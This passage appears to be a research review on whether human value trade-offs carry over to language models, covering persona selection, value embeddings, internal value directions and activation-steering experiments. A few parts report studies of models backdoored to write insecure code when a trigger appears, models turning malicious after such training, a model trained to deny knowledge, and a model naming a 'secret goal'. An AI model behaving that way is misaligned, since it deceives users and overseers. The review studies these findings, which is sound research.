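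Training is a closer parallel, because the same conflict can appear in thousands of examples and each one can change the weights. The developer settles the conflict by choosing which answers to reward, so discomfort isn't necessary. The model may not have to weaken either value overall, because it might learn to defer to users in one kind of conversation and to act independently in another. Hunter and colleagues cite a similar pattern in an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models then misbehaved in other areas only when the trigger was present.

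### Dissatisfaction with oneself

Rokeach thought people change their values when they realise they fall short of their own standards. The idea builds on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people dislike inconsistency among their beliefs and actions and try to remove it.

Self-confrontation changes values, but it is less clear that dissatisfaction is the reason. Bardi and Goodwin report in *The Dual Route to Value Change* that the amount of change did not depend on whether participants believed the information or accepted the interpretation of their values. Belief should have mattered if people changed only because they had learned an unwelcome truth, and Bardi and Goodwin conclude that automatic processes must also be involved. Maio and colleagues asked the Cardiff students how satisfied they were with their first ranking, but did not use the answers to explain the changes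 because the question was about the whole ranking, not the values the researchers were promoting.

Dissatisfaction also explains only why a neglected value becomes more important. It doesn't explain why someone who has decided to care more about equality would care less about wealth. If values form a hierarchy, as Rokeach proposed, some value must drop when another rises, but it need not be wealth.

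A chat model can describe its own values, and if a user points out that its answers contradict them, its next answer may be more consistent. The model has learned from a lot of text in which people admit a fault and then do better, so it could do this without feeling dissatisfied. The change would last only while the criticism remained in the conversation.

Psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory is a better parallel to training. Bem proposed that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, so someone who keeps volunteering may conclude that they care about others. Training a model on kind answers could have a similar effect if the model comes to write as the sort of person who would give them.

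### Approval and adaptation

Bardi and Goodwin describe two routes by which surroundings can change a person's values. On the automatic route, something in the environment brings a value to mind without the person noticing. In their example, a woman from a collectivist culture has just moved to an individualist country. When her flatmate suggests a trip to a spa, the local language makes her think of pleasure instead of the expense. On the effortful route, something makes a person question a value they had taken for granted. Maio and Olson found that asking people for the reasons behind their values could change those values, unless they already had good arguments for them.

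Changes by either route are usually temporary. To last, they normally need the same cue or challenge again and again, although one long discussion can be enough if the person leaves it convinced. Bardi and Goodwin list five things that can start the process:

- *Priming.* Chinese participants who were fluent in English gave more weight to individualistic values when they answered a questionnaire in English than when they answered it in Chinese.
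- *Adaptation.* Employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work had become more self-directed ten years later.
- *Identification.* New employees' values changed as a result of time spent with mentors.
- *Consistency maintenance.* This includes Rokeach's procedure and the process that Bem described.
- *Direct persuasion.* People often resist it. It works best on values that they have no strong opinion about or already consider important.

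Adaptation is the most promising explanation for a fall in opposing values. People tend to adopt the values that their surroundings encourage and care less about those they can't pursue. An office that rewards competition and leaves no time to help colleagues could lead its staff to value achievement more and benevolence less. Security is an exception, because people who lack it want it more. For example, it became more important to people after the Oklahoma City bombing and the 2005 London bombings.

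Prompting a model resembles priming a person, and reward training resembles adaptation. But a model has no unmet need for safety, so we have no reason to expect it to value security more when training fails to reward security. A model also has no friends or colleagues to please, so approval affects it only through the people or programs that score its answers.

Training on those scores could still give a model the human pattern. If raters who are supposed to reward kindness also mark down boasting, training will reduce boasting as it increases kindness. The trade-off then comes from the raters' sense of which qualities belong together. A program that scored only kindness would not apply this pressure.

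### Associations in language

The circle might also come from the meanings of words. A person filling in a questionnaire could think carefully about how much they value *helpful*, then give *forgiving* a similar rating because it means something similar. If they rated the remaining values this way, their answers would form a circle even if they had consulted their motives only at the start.

Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values: Inter-value structure in memory*, tested this possibility by measuring how quickly students at Cardiff University judged pairs of values. People usually make a judgement faster when they have just made a related one, so the times give some indication of how values are linked in memory. There were three experiments:

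1. Forty-four students rated the importance of two values in succession. They rated the second value faster when it was close to the first on the circle or opposite it than when the two were unrelated.
2. Fifty-two students chose the more important value in each pair. They took longest when the values were close together and were fastest when they were opposites. This makes sense because people usually rank opposing values further apart, which makes the choice easier.
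3. Forty-eight students repeated the rating task and then judged how closely related in meaning the values in each pair were.

In the third experiment, students were faster when the two values were more closely related in meaning. But controlling for this reduced the estimated advantage for close and opposite values by only about 8%. Pakizeh and colleagues conclude that people's memories also link values through the motives behind them.

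In these experiments, all the students saw the same twenty or so pairs, so a few unusually easy or difficult ones could have affected the results. It is also unclear whether the students counted opposites as related in meaning. If they didn't, the researchers controlled for links between similar words, such as *kind* and *helpful*, but not for links between opposites, such as *hot* and *cold*. The response times show that values are connected in memory, but they don't show that raising one value lowers another.

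These results don't rule out language as a source of the pattern in models. A model learns much more from text than which words have similar meanings. It also learns from descriptions of conflicting motives, such as sentences about people who neglected their friends to get ahead. A language model meets the basic requirement for learned association more clearly than it meets those for the other proposed causes.

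### The argument that the pattern carries over

The argument for expecting the human pattern in models has three premises: models learn from human text, the text reflects which values go together, and training selects among human-like characters. If all three are true, training a model towards one value should also shift it towards the other values of characters who hold that value.

Few people dispute that models learn from human text. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a very large collection of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model has to represent people's goals and beliefs to do this well. In one story that they had a model continue, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David is torn between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions, and he gives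 her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model needs some grasp of the conflict between benevolence and achievement.

Some evidence also suggests that text reflects which values go together. When people judge only the meanings of value words, the resulting maps resemble Schwartz's circle. Text also changes with what people care about. In a study that Bardi and colleagues cite, American newspapers used more words about security at the start of the Second World War and during the Cold War. But text may exaggerate the conflicts between values, because fictional characters such as ruthless tycoons and selfless nurses make better stories than real people who care moderately about both money and others.

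The premise about characters is the persona selection model. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from its original training text. Further training then refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the answer in that example. Training on it should make the Assistant more like that character.

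In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues consider too strong, this process resembles Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence:

probability of a character after training ∝ probability before × how likely that character is to give the training answer

Suppose that 40% of the characters a model could portray are caring but not ambitious, 40% are ambitious but not caring, 10% are both, and 10% are neither. A caring character gives a kind answer to a certain question with probability 0.8, and an uncaring one does so with probability 0.2, whether or not the character is ambitious. After one update on that kind answer, the share of caring characters rises from 50% to 80%, and the share of ambitious ones falls from 50% to 32%. If each of the four types had made up 25% of the characters, the share of ambitious ones would have stayed at 50%.

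If the persona selection model is right, studies that compare different people would be more relevant than studies of change within a person. The fall in ambition in the example comes entirely from differences between characters, and no character has to change. In raw ratings, however, people who score one value highly often rate its opposite slightly higher than average too. A model that reflected those ratings might show little or no absolute fall in opposing values, though the fall might be large if the model reflected the sharper contrasts of fiction instead.

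Marks and colleagues cite several results in support of persona selection. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people, even though the training examples contained only code. This makes sense if the training favoured malicious characters. Training no longer had this broad effect when the user in the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing such code on request isn't evidence of malice. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern in GPT-4o that was active when it processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model misbehave more, and weakening it made the model misbehave less.

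These results make persona selection plausible for malice, which affects many kinds of behaviour. They are less informative about ordinary values such as achievement and tradition, which both good and bad characters can hold.

### Objections to the argument

The associations a model learns need not govern its behaviour. It can predict that a generous character will be modest without being modest in its own answers. Wang and colleagues partly answer this objection, because changing the internal patterns they found changed how the model behaved. But Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of a model's behaviour comes from the Assistant character.

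They discuss the possibility that training teaches a model to switch between characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a well-informed character who lies. Or, when the Olympics come up, it could portray an honest character whose knowledge ends in 2020, and otherwise portray a well-informed one. Each answer would then fit a believable person, but no single believable person would give all of them. A model that switched like this could express strong benevolence in some conversations and strong ambition in others, without the compromise a single person would have to make.

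Training updates need not follow the associations either. Training changes whatever makes the desired answers more likely, which may be a writing style or a narrow habit rather than a character. Hunter and colleagues found that imitation and reward training aimed at the same traits had different side effects, which the persona selection model does not explain. They call the model "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive. Marks and colleagues point out that reward training can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as in programs that taught themselves chess and Go. They expect that much more of this training could make models less like human characters, though they had not noticed this during 2025.

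Some of the characters a model can draw on aren't human. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it completed the sentence with making paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. If a model draws on fictional machines, training it to be helpful could bring in traits that people don't associate with a helpful person. Developers can also change which values go together by adding new stories about AI systems to the training text.

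A further objection is that a model has no lasting life in which conflicts recur. A person who tries to be both obedient and independent faces the consequences year after year, while a model can obey one user and be independent with another without any consequences for itself. However, choices within one answer still force trade-offs. If a user asks for help taking credit for a colleague's work, the model can't fully serve both the user's ambition and the colleague's interests. If the developer rewards refusal, training will favour concern for others over ambition in cases like this.

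This reply works only when the two values conflict. It gives no reason for the model to become less ambitious when a user wants to train for a marathon and doing so would harm nobody else. Even when the values do conflict, the developer is training directly against one of them, so the decline in that value isn't strictly spillover.

### What each cause predicts for a model

Suppose that a developer trains a model towards benevolence and then measures how strongly its answers express power. The proposed causes predict different results:

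| Cause | When power should fall |
|---|---|
| Limited resources | Only in answers where kindness and power compete for the same space or decision |
| Recurring conflict | After repeated training on situations that set the two against each other, and more with more repetitions |
| Dissatisfaction with oneself | After criticism that the model's answers contradict its stated values, and only while the criticism is in the conversation |
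| Approval and adaptation | When the people or programs scoring the answers also mark down power, even if they don't intend to |
| Learned association | Even when the training examples involve no conflict and the scoring ignores power |

A developer could test for learned association by training a model on kind answers to questions where status is not at stake, such as how to comfort a grieving neighbour, and then testing it on questions about status that don't affect anyone else's welfare, such as whether to aim for a senior title. The developer would also need to train towards unrelated values for comparison, because some values move easily whatever the target, as Abootorabi and colleagues point out about steering. If the weight the model gives to power still fell more after training for kindness than after the other training, the limits of a single answer could not explain it, and learned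 association would be the most likely cause. If it fell only on questions where status conflicts with another person's welfare, the model would have learned which value to put first, without giving status less weight elsewhere.

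## Whether language models relate values to one another as people do

Training a model on kind answers can lower the priority it gives to status through learned association only if the model already links kindness with status. Researchers have looked for such links in three places. First, a model may correctly rate how closely values are related, placing generosity closer to tolerance than to ambition. Second, its own answers may follow those relations, giving power low priority whenever they give benevolence high priority. Third, the directions in its activations that correspond to values may lie at angles like those on Schwartz's circle. A model can have one of these without the others. For instance, it might identify other people's values perfectly and still give every value the same rating on a questionnaire.

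### What models know about values

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent what a text means. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) computed embeddings for the 57 portraits in the revised version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which has three portraits for each of the nineteen values. They used answers from people in 49 countries to check whether people tend to rate values with similar embeddings alike.

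The embeddings matched the human data well. Across the 171 pairs of values, similarity in the embeddings correlated at 0.74 with the human correlations, accounting for 55% of their variation. On a map drawn from the embeddings of the best of five models, power was roughly opposite universalism, and conformity was roughly opposite self-direction. Some values were out of place. Stimulation, for example, was much closer to hedonism than it is in human data.

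The raw embeddings lacked the negative correlations that the theory requires, because all the portraits share a style and a sentence structure. Pellert and colleagues solved this by subtracting the average of all 57 embeddings from each one. They treat each position in the embedding as one person rating all the portraits, so the subtraction removes each "person's" average rating, as centring does, and guarantees some negative correlations. The match with the human pattern is therefore evidence that the model captures which values are close in meaning, but the negative correlations don't show that it treats any two values as being in conflict.

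The model may also have seen the questionnaire during training, since it is freely available online. Pellert and colleagues doubt this matters much, because they gave the model no hint that they were looking for a value structure. Regardless, Coelho and colleagues noted that similarity of meaning is only a weak guide to people's priorities.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' knowledge of values by looking at their mistakes. The models were given 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten basic values, and asked which value each text expressed most clearly. One text, for example, said that people should study and gain knowledge on their own, which expresses self-direction. The 20 models in the main analysis chose the expected value 68% of the time and included it among their top three 89% of the time.

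When the models were wrong, they picked a neighbouring value on the circle 50.9% of the time, compared with 24.4% expected from how often each model wrongly chose each label. They picked the directly opposite value 6.4% of the time, compared with an expected 10.8%. The texts may have been unusually easy for models, because the researchers kept only those that two other AI models had labelled identically. However, people then labelled all the texts independently, and the results were much the same for the 611 texts on which both human annotators confirmed the label.

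Some of the confusions went mostly one way. The models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of the universalism texts, but made the reverse mistake in only 2.9% of the benevolence texts. A circle cannot represent this asymmetry, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. The asymmetry can also distort measurements of spillover. If training made a model express more universalism and nothing else, a judge model that mistakes universalism for benevolence would record some of the new answers as benevolence, and a compatible value would appear to have risen when none had. The rate of this error varied widely between models, reaching 80% in one, so researchers should check their judge for it before using it.

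### What their answers show

A model may know that kindness and ambition conflict without ranking one low when it ranks the other high. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2024), Rozen and colleagues tested whether models' answers to a value questionnaire had the same structure as people's. The answers matched human data closely when the researchers told the model to answer as a person who emphasises a particular value, but much less closely under ordinary prompts. This suggests that the models of that time could portray people with coherent values but did not show the same coherence by default. Because the differences between answers came from the characters the researchers had asked for, the study is better evidence that models know how human values relate than that they have a value hierarchy of their own.

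In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models. They placed each question in 625 imagined situations, which varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk and social rank, and converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values. They compared these scores with those of about 95,000 people. The models' profiles clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range, and nine of the twelve leading commercial models listed in the results scored highest on stimulation.

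Several models scored high on values that should conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on stimulation, achievement and conformity, although stimulation and conformity belong to opposing groups. A small Llama model scored highest on achievement, benevolence and hedonism, although achievement and benevolence are directly opposite each other when the ten values are evenly spaced. At first sight, these models don't seem to trade off opposing values at all.

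The scoring is a more likely explanation. The human respondents' top three values were universalism, power and conformity, and universalism and power are also opposites. Power usually comes last when people answer Schwartz's own questionnaires. The World Values Survey was not designed to measure his values, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models decide which values each question reflects. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which are opposing values. Answering that friends are very important therefore earns full marks toward both, which raises both scores whatever the person or model cares about.

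The imagined situations offer a slightly better test, because they show which scores move together within one model. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most as the situations changed, while universalism and benevolence barely moved. If power and universalism traded off strictly, a large shift in one should have come with a large shift in the other. This evidence is also weak, because the questions overlap. The same design would work much better with a separate set of questions for each value. Researchers could then check whether the situations that raise a model's power score also lower its benevolence score.

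Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used a method that forces trade-offs. They wrote 140 moral statements based on Schwartz's nineteen values and had 35 people sort them into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with eight at each extreme and 28 in the middle. Twelve models each ranked the same statements ten times at each of two randomness settings, and the researchers divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes.

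Because the fixed columns force a ranking, the sorts can show which statements a model places lower when it places kindness high, but not whether it gives power less weight in absolute terms. Zheng and colleagues compared the distances between statements on a map of the models' sorts with those on a map of the human sorts. The two sets of distances barely matched, with correlations from −0.04 to 0.18. Another measure, which first rotates one map to fit the other, gave at most 0.37. In five of the 24 combinations of model and setting, the ten sorts were too similar for the researchers to draw a map.

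The low scores could, however, result from how the maps were made. The human map reflects differences between 35 people with different outlooks, while each model's map reflects differences between repeated attempts by one model. If one person did the sort ten times, the small differences between attempts would probably not resemble the disagreements among 35 people either. A simpler comparison avoids this problem by correlating each model's average sort in each setting with whichever of three typical human outlooks it resembled most. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. The models therefore had different priorities from these 35 people, but people with very different priorities can still relate values to one another in the same circular pattern.

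The answers also depended heavily on wording. When Zheng and colleagues rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the two wordings correlated at 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other. At least on this task, then, GPT-5.1 has no single value hierarchy to compare with the human one.

None of these studies of answers shows that opposing values trade off in models without special prompting.

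### Directions inside the model

Researchers can avoid questionnaires by looking at a model's activations. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* collected models' answers to thousands of real user questions, with and without a prompt to prioritise a value. A second model separated the answers that expressed the value from those that didn't. For both prompted and unprompted answers, the difference between the two sets' average activations gave a direction for that value. The researchers then extracted what the two directions had in common for each of the ten values.

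In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among these ten shared directions. Two dimensions would capture only 22% if the ten directions were at right angles to one another, so the values lie close to a plane. On a plot of the two dimensions, the values clustered into Schwartz's four higher-order groups.

Values can lie close to a plane without forming a circle in the right order. To test the order, the researchers rotated and rescaled each model's plot to match the theoretical circle as closely as possible, then measured the fit from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). They repeated this with random directions unrelated to values.

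| Model | Four groups: value directions | Four groups: random directions | Ten values: value directions | Ten values: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 |

Four points are so easy to rotate into place that even random directions score above 0.5, which makes the high fit for the four groups less impressive. For the ten values, two of the three models barely did better than random. Shuffling the names of the values lowered the fit to about 0.17, so the order isn't arbitrary. The results support a rough division into the four groups in the larger Qwen model, but give much weaker support for the detailed order that the formula for side effects relies on.

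The circle also disappeared when the researchers analysed the differences between the prompted and unprompted directions. Prompting shifted the directions for all ten values in a similar way (an average cosine of 0.48 between the shifts), and the researchers link this common shift to following instructions. Prompting a model to express a value may therefore have some effects that depend very little on which value is chosen.

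Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, found a less human-like arrangement. For each value, they had GPT-4o write 100 short texts in which someone acts on the value, and 100 matching texts in which someone acts against it in the same setting. They matched the settings because their first texts about security were full of words such as *digital* and *financial*, which a classifier could detect instead of the value itself. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of text, and used the direction that best separated them to represent the value.

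In Llama-2-7B, values from the same higher-order group had similar directions, as the theory predicts. But some opposing values also had similar directions, including security and self-direction, which are directly opposite each other when the values are spaced evenly around a circle. Jin and colleagues conclude that models do not replicate the human value system.

The method may be partly responsible. In every pair, one text embraces a value and the other resists it, so each classifier could have learned partly to tell embracing from resisting, whatever the value. That would make all ten directions more alike, just as a habit of giving high ratings makes all of a person's values look more alike.

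A small calculation shows how much a common component can matter. Suppose that the direction for security is *c* + *a* and the direction for self-direction is *c* − *a*. Here *c* is the component that all values share, and *a* is at a right angle to it and distinguishes the two values. If *c* is twice as long as *a*, the cosine between the two directions is:

(2² − 1²) / (2² + 1²) = 3/5 = 0.6

The two directions are therefore quite similar. If we subtract the shared component, *a* and −*a* remain, and their cosine is −1. Principal component analysis, the method behind the plots in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, normally subtracts the average direction first, whereas Jin and colleagues compared the directions without subtracting it. The two studies could be describing much the same arrangement, with and without the average subtracted. They also used different models and contrasts,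 so only analysing the same directions both ways could settle this.

### Why a map does not predict what will move

The embedding and recognition studies suggest that models represent the relations among values somewhat as people do, as the argument from human text requires. But a model may use this representation only to predict how people behave. The representation could therefore be very accurate and still have no influence on what happens when a developer trains the model to be kinder.

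Internal directions are closer to behaviour, because researchers can add them to a model's activations. If a researcher adds the direction for one value with strength *s*, simple geometry gives the immediate effect on another:

change along the direction for value *j* = *s* × cos(angle between the two directions)

This resembles the formula for side effects, but it uses the angle that researchers measure in the model between the original directions, before any centring. In the example above, pushing the model towards security would increase its activation along the direction for self-direction by 0.6 times the strength of the push. A developer who looked only at the centred map would expect a decrease, because the two values are exact opposites there.

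Even a correctly measured angle between two value directions predicts only the immediate effect of shifting the model along one of them. The model's later layers process the altered activations further, and they may amplify the change or be unaffected by it. A classifier can also find a direction that shows which value a text expresses but has little influence on what the model writes. The effects of fine-tuning are even harder to predict from a map of these directions, because fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the activations. Training a model towards benevolence could move the direction for power as well as the model's position along it.

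Kang and colleagues addressed cause and effect more directly in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) by estimating causal graphs for two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. An arrow from one value to another in these graphs means that changing the first should change the second. Because arrows can run one way only, a causal graph can describe side effects that a circular model of values can't. For example, raising benevolence might lower power even if lowering power had no effect on benevolence. The models' graphs differed considerably from human value systems, even though both models had been through alignment training.

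If these graphs are right, a developer who relied on the human circle would sometimes watch the wrong values for side effects. But estimating arrows from patterns in a model's answers requires strong assumptions, in particular that no unmeasured factor affects several values at once. A general tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes would be such a factor, and it could make unrelated values look connected. The arrows are therefore predictions, and to test them, or the angles between directions, researchers have to record the side effects they expect, then change one value and measure all the others separately. Abootorabi and colleagues' work on the geometry of twenty values moves towards such a test, because they steer models towards the values as well as comparing how closely the values are related.

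## Steering one value inside a running model

Abootorabi and colleagues tested for side effects by steering models towards twenty values, one at a time, and measuring how the others changed. The values were the nineteen in Schwartz's refined theory, plus objectivity, a form of universalism concerned with truth and reason.

### From contrasting answers to a steering direction

The researchers built a set of 26,428 examples. Each has a question, an answer that expresses one of the values, and an answer meant to be neutral about that value. Most examples came from real arguments on topics such as politics and religion, which human annotators had already labelled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question, used the reason given for that conclusion as the answer that expresses the value, and had a language model write the neutral answer. They checked 100 generated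 examples by hand and found that 89% were valid.

They compared seven steering methods. The simplest, contrastive activation addition, works in four steps:

1. Take about 180 pairs of answers for one value.
2. Run the model on each question with each of its two answers, and record the activations at one layer. The researchers chose the layer where the two kinds of answer were easiest to tell apart.
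3. Subtract the activations for the neutral answer from those for the other answer, and average the differences over all the pairs. The result is the steering direction.
4. While the model answers a new question, add the direction to its activations at that layer.

As formulas:

direction = average of (activations with the value − activations without it)

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

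Subtraction removes whatever the two answers share, such as the topic of the question, but keeps anything that consistently differs between them, which may include writing style as well as the value. Steering also has to be applied at the right strength. In one Qwen model, it worked best between 15 and 20 and got worse above that.

Three other methods start from differences in activations. Sparse activation steering breaks the activations down into simpler features and looks for the difference in those features. SphericalSteer rotates the activations towards the value without changing their overall size, and ODESteer moves them in a series of small steps.

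The remaining three methods look for a direction that produces the wanted answers. OPT adds a trial vector to the activations and measures how probable each answer becomes. It adjusts the vector in small steps to make the answer with the value more probable and the neutral one less probable. The model's weights don't change. BiPO is similar, but also trains the vector so that subtracting it has the opposite effect. COLD-Steer estimates how one small step of training would shift the activations and applies that shift directly.

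An optimised vector only has to change the model's answer and may be unrelated to how the model represents the value, so there is less reason to expect it to change related values too.

### Which directions match the circle

To compare the directions with Schwartz's circle, the researchers subtracted the average of all twenty directions from each one and calculated the cosine between every pair. They correlated the ranking of these 190 cosines with the ranking the circle predicts, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The table also shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of questions on which the model chose the answer expressing the target value over the neutral one.

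| Method | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain in target, Qwen | Match, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain in target, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | +10.0 | 0.42 | +19.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | +11.7 | 0.50 | +17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | +9.4 | 0.49 | +17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | +9.7 | 0.31 | +6.6 |
| BiPO (optimised) | 0.12 | +8.9 | 0.11 | +6.3 |
| OPT (optimised) | 0.11 | +9.6 | −0.05 | +6.0 |
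| COLD-Steer (optimised) | 0.03 | +5.5 | −0.04 | +7.5 |
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

On Qwen, most of the optimised directions moved the target about as well as the others, but none of them matched the circle better than chance. On Llama, the three methods that best matched the circle moved the target two to three times as far as the optimised ones, so strength could explain part of the difference in match. ODESteer is a useful check on this explanation, because it moved the target on Llama no further than the optimised methods did, and its directions still matched the circle moderately well.

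The researchers found a similar split when they used moral foundations theory, which groups moral concerns such as care and loyalty into two families. Directions taken from activation differences were more alike within a family than between families, but the optimised directions showed little or no such grouping.

The match with the circle is real but less certain than the published significance levels imply (below one in ten trillion for the best method), because the test treats the 190 pairs as independent although each direction appears in 19 of them. The labels could also have created some of the match. Annotators often labelled one argument with several values, and an argument labelled with both caring and tolerance can be used to build both directions, which makes them more alike. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, which then made up about half the sample,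 the three best matches on Qwen fell to between 0.31 and 0.36. The match in the unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of sample may account for some of the drop. The match for the optimised directions stayed close to zero.

Larger models matched the circle better. With contrastive activation addition, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the largest one tested, and from 0.13 to 0.41 across three sizes of Gemma 3. But the study reports both 0.37 and 0.50 for this method on Llama-3.1-8B, so small differences between models mean little.

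Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into the kind of chatbot people use, weakened the match. On Qwen, it fell from 0.51 to 0.33 for sparse activation steering and from 0.46 to 0.24 for contrastive activation addition.

### Whether steering suppresses opposing values

To measure side effects, Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of the twenty values in turn and tested the other nineteen, which gives 380 effects for each method. An effect is the change in how often the model chose an answer expressing the tested value over a neutral one. This is a good design because all twenty scores can rise together.

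The researchers conclude that steering with a direction that fits the circle "suppresses" opposing values. But they centred the effects before analysing them. Each raw effect of steering towards value A on value B has four parts:

raw effect = overall average + extra push from A's direction + extra movement in B + part specific to the pair

The second part exists because some directions have stronger effects than others, and the third because some values move more easily. Drift is the spillover that appears in B whichever value is targeted, and it is the sum of the overall average and the extra movement in B. Centring leaves only the part specific to the pair.

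That is a sensible way to test whether A and B have a special relationship, but, as with centred ratings, it cannot show whether B fell. Suppose steering towards benevolence raises universalism by 12 points and achievement by 4, the average rise is 8, and all values move equally easily. After centring, achievement scores −4, although it rose. The appendices give each method's average gain in the target value, but not the 380 raw effects or the averages the researchers subtracted. The researchers have released their code and data, so others could calculate these figures.

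Many of the raw effects may have been positive. Most of the answers expressing a value were reasons people had written in favour of something, while the model that wrote the neutral answers was told to raise objections, for instance about cost, evidence or unintended consequences. A direction built from such pairs might partly steer a model towards supporting things rather than objecting to them, which would raise its score on all twenty values.

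The centred scores can still show whether the effects run in the right order around the circle. The researchers averaged these scores at each of the ten possible distances from the target and rated how steadily the averages declined from neighbours to opposites, with 1 meaning a perfect decline. On Qwen, the four methods based on activation differences were rated between 0.33 and 0.83, and the optimised methods between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the activation-difference methods were rated between 0.43 and 0.99, and the optimised methods below zero. With only ten distances, a rating of 0.33 or 0.43 could easily be chance, but the highest ratings are unlikely to be.

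So the side effects of the better methods follow the human order, at least relative to one another. Across all 14 combinations of method and model, side effects were more circle-like when the directions matched the circle more closely (a correlation of 0.84). They were also more circle-like when the target value increased more (0.78), and with only 14 cases the difference between these correlations means little. The researchers ran this test only on models without instruction tuning, where the match with the circle was strongest.

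### Measuring spillover against the unsteered model

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured side effects without centring. They steered models that were answering questions about climate change towards one of four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. A judge model then compared each steered answer with the same model's unsteered answer and decided which put more emphasis on each value. The researchers define three quantities:

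- The *target effect* is how often the steered answer puts more emphasis on the target value, with ties counting as half.
- *Spillover* is the same figure averaged over the other three values.
- The *net steering effect* is the target effect minus spillover.

For the first two, 50% means no change. A high net effect can therefore come from a rise in the target value, a fall in the other values, or both, so it helps to look at the two parts separately.

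The researchers took their main directions from the difference in activations between neutral prompts and prompts that asked the model to speak for a value. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. Pan and colleagues attribute this overlap to a general shift towards opinionated answers that all four directions share.

They corrected for the overlap by subtracting some of the other directions. Suppose that two directions have a cosine of 0.8, so that adding one unit of the first also moves the model 0.8 units along the second. If the researchers instead add 2.78 units of the first and subtract 2.22 units of the second, the movements are:

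along the first: 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 = 1

along the second: 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22 = 0

With four values, the same calculation uses the inverse of the table of cosines. The correction worked to different degrees in different models:

| Model | Correction | Target effect | Spillover | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 55.2% | 49.4% | +5.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% | +14.0% |
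| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 50.2% | 48.9% | +1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 52.9% | 48.9% | +4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 59.6% | 57.1% | +2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 65.0% | 57.8% | +7.2% |

In the smaller Llama model, most of the improvement came from a fall in the other values. The correction is designed to push the model away from those other directions, so the fall isn't a natural side effect of raising the target. In one example, the researchers steered the model towards accuracy and asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation. The response without the correction argued that insulation saves money, while the response with it recommended taking photographs and measuring how well the walls hold heat.

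The results for Qwen show that steering towards one value can raise the others too. In that case, centred scores would make a smaller rise look like a fall.

The overlap between directions poorly predicted how much the other values would rise. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines averaged about 0.7, so if emphasis in the text followed the activations, a target effect 5 points above 50% should have brought spillover 3 or 4 points above 50%. Spillover was instead slightly below 50%. But in a smaller test with 20 questions and the same strength, uncorrected spillover was 64%, so the true size of the side effects is uncertain. Using GPT-4o as a second judge gave almost the same net effect for the corrected method, although the two judges agreed on only 59% of individual comparisons.

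Pan and colleagues also tested prompts, and for these they published absolute scores. They asked a model to answer 20 questions from the standpoint of each value, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 10. The prompted value rose by 2.2 points on average, and the others fell by 0.3. Prompting for social justice raised concern for future generations by 0.9 points, but prompting for future generations raised social justice by only 0.05. This is another one-way effect that doesn't fit a circular arrangement of values. The small falls could be due to the limited space in an answer. These four values also have no agreed opposites, so the experiment couldn't test whether opposing values fall more than unrelated ones.

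### Asking for more or less of a value

In Pan and colleagues' main test, a plain instruction to emphasise the target value produced a net effect of 16.9%, statistically no different from the 14.0% for corrected steering. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on such prompts in *VALUEFLOW*. They also tried adding directions to the activations of Qwen3-32B, but this gave them only limited control.

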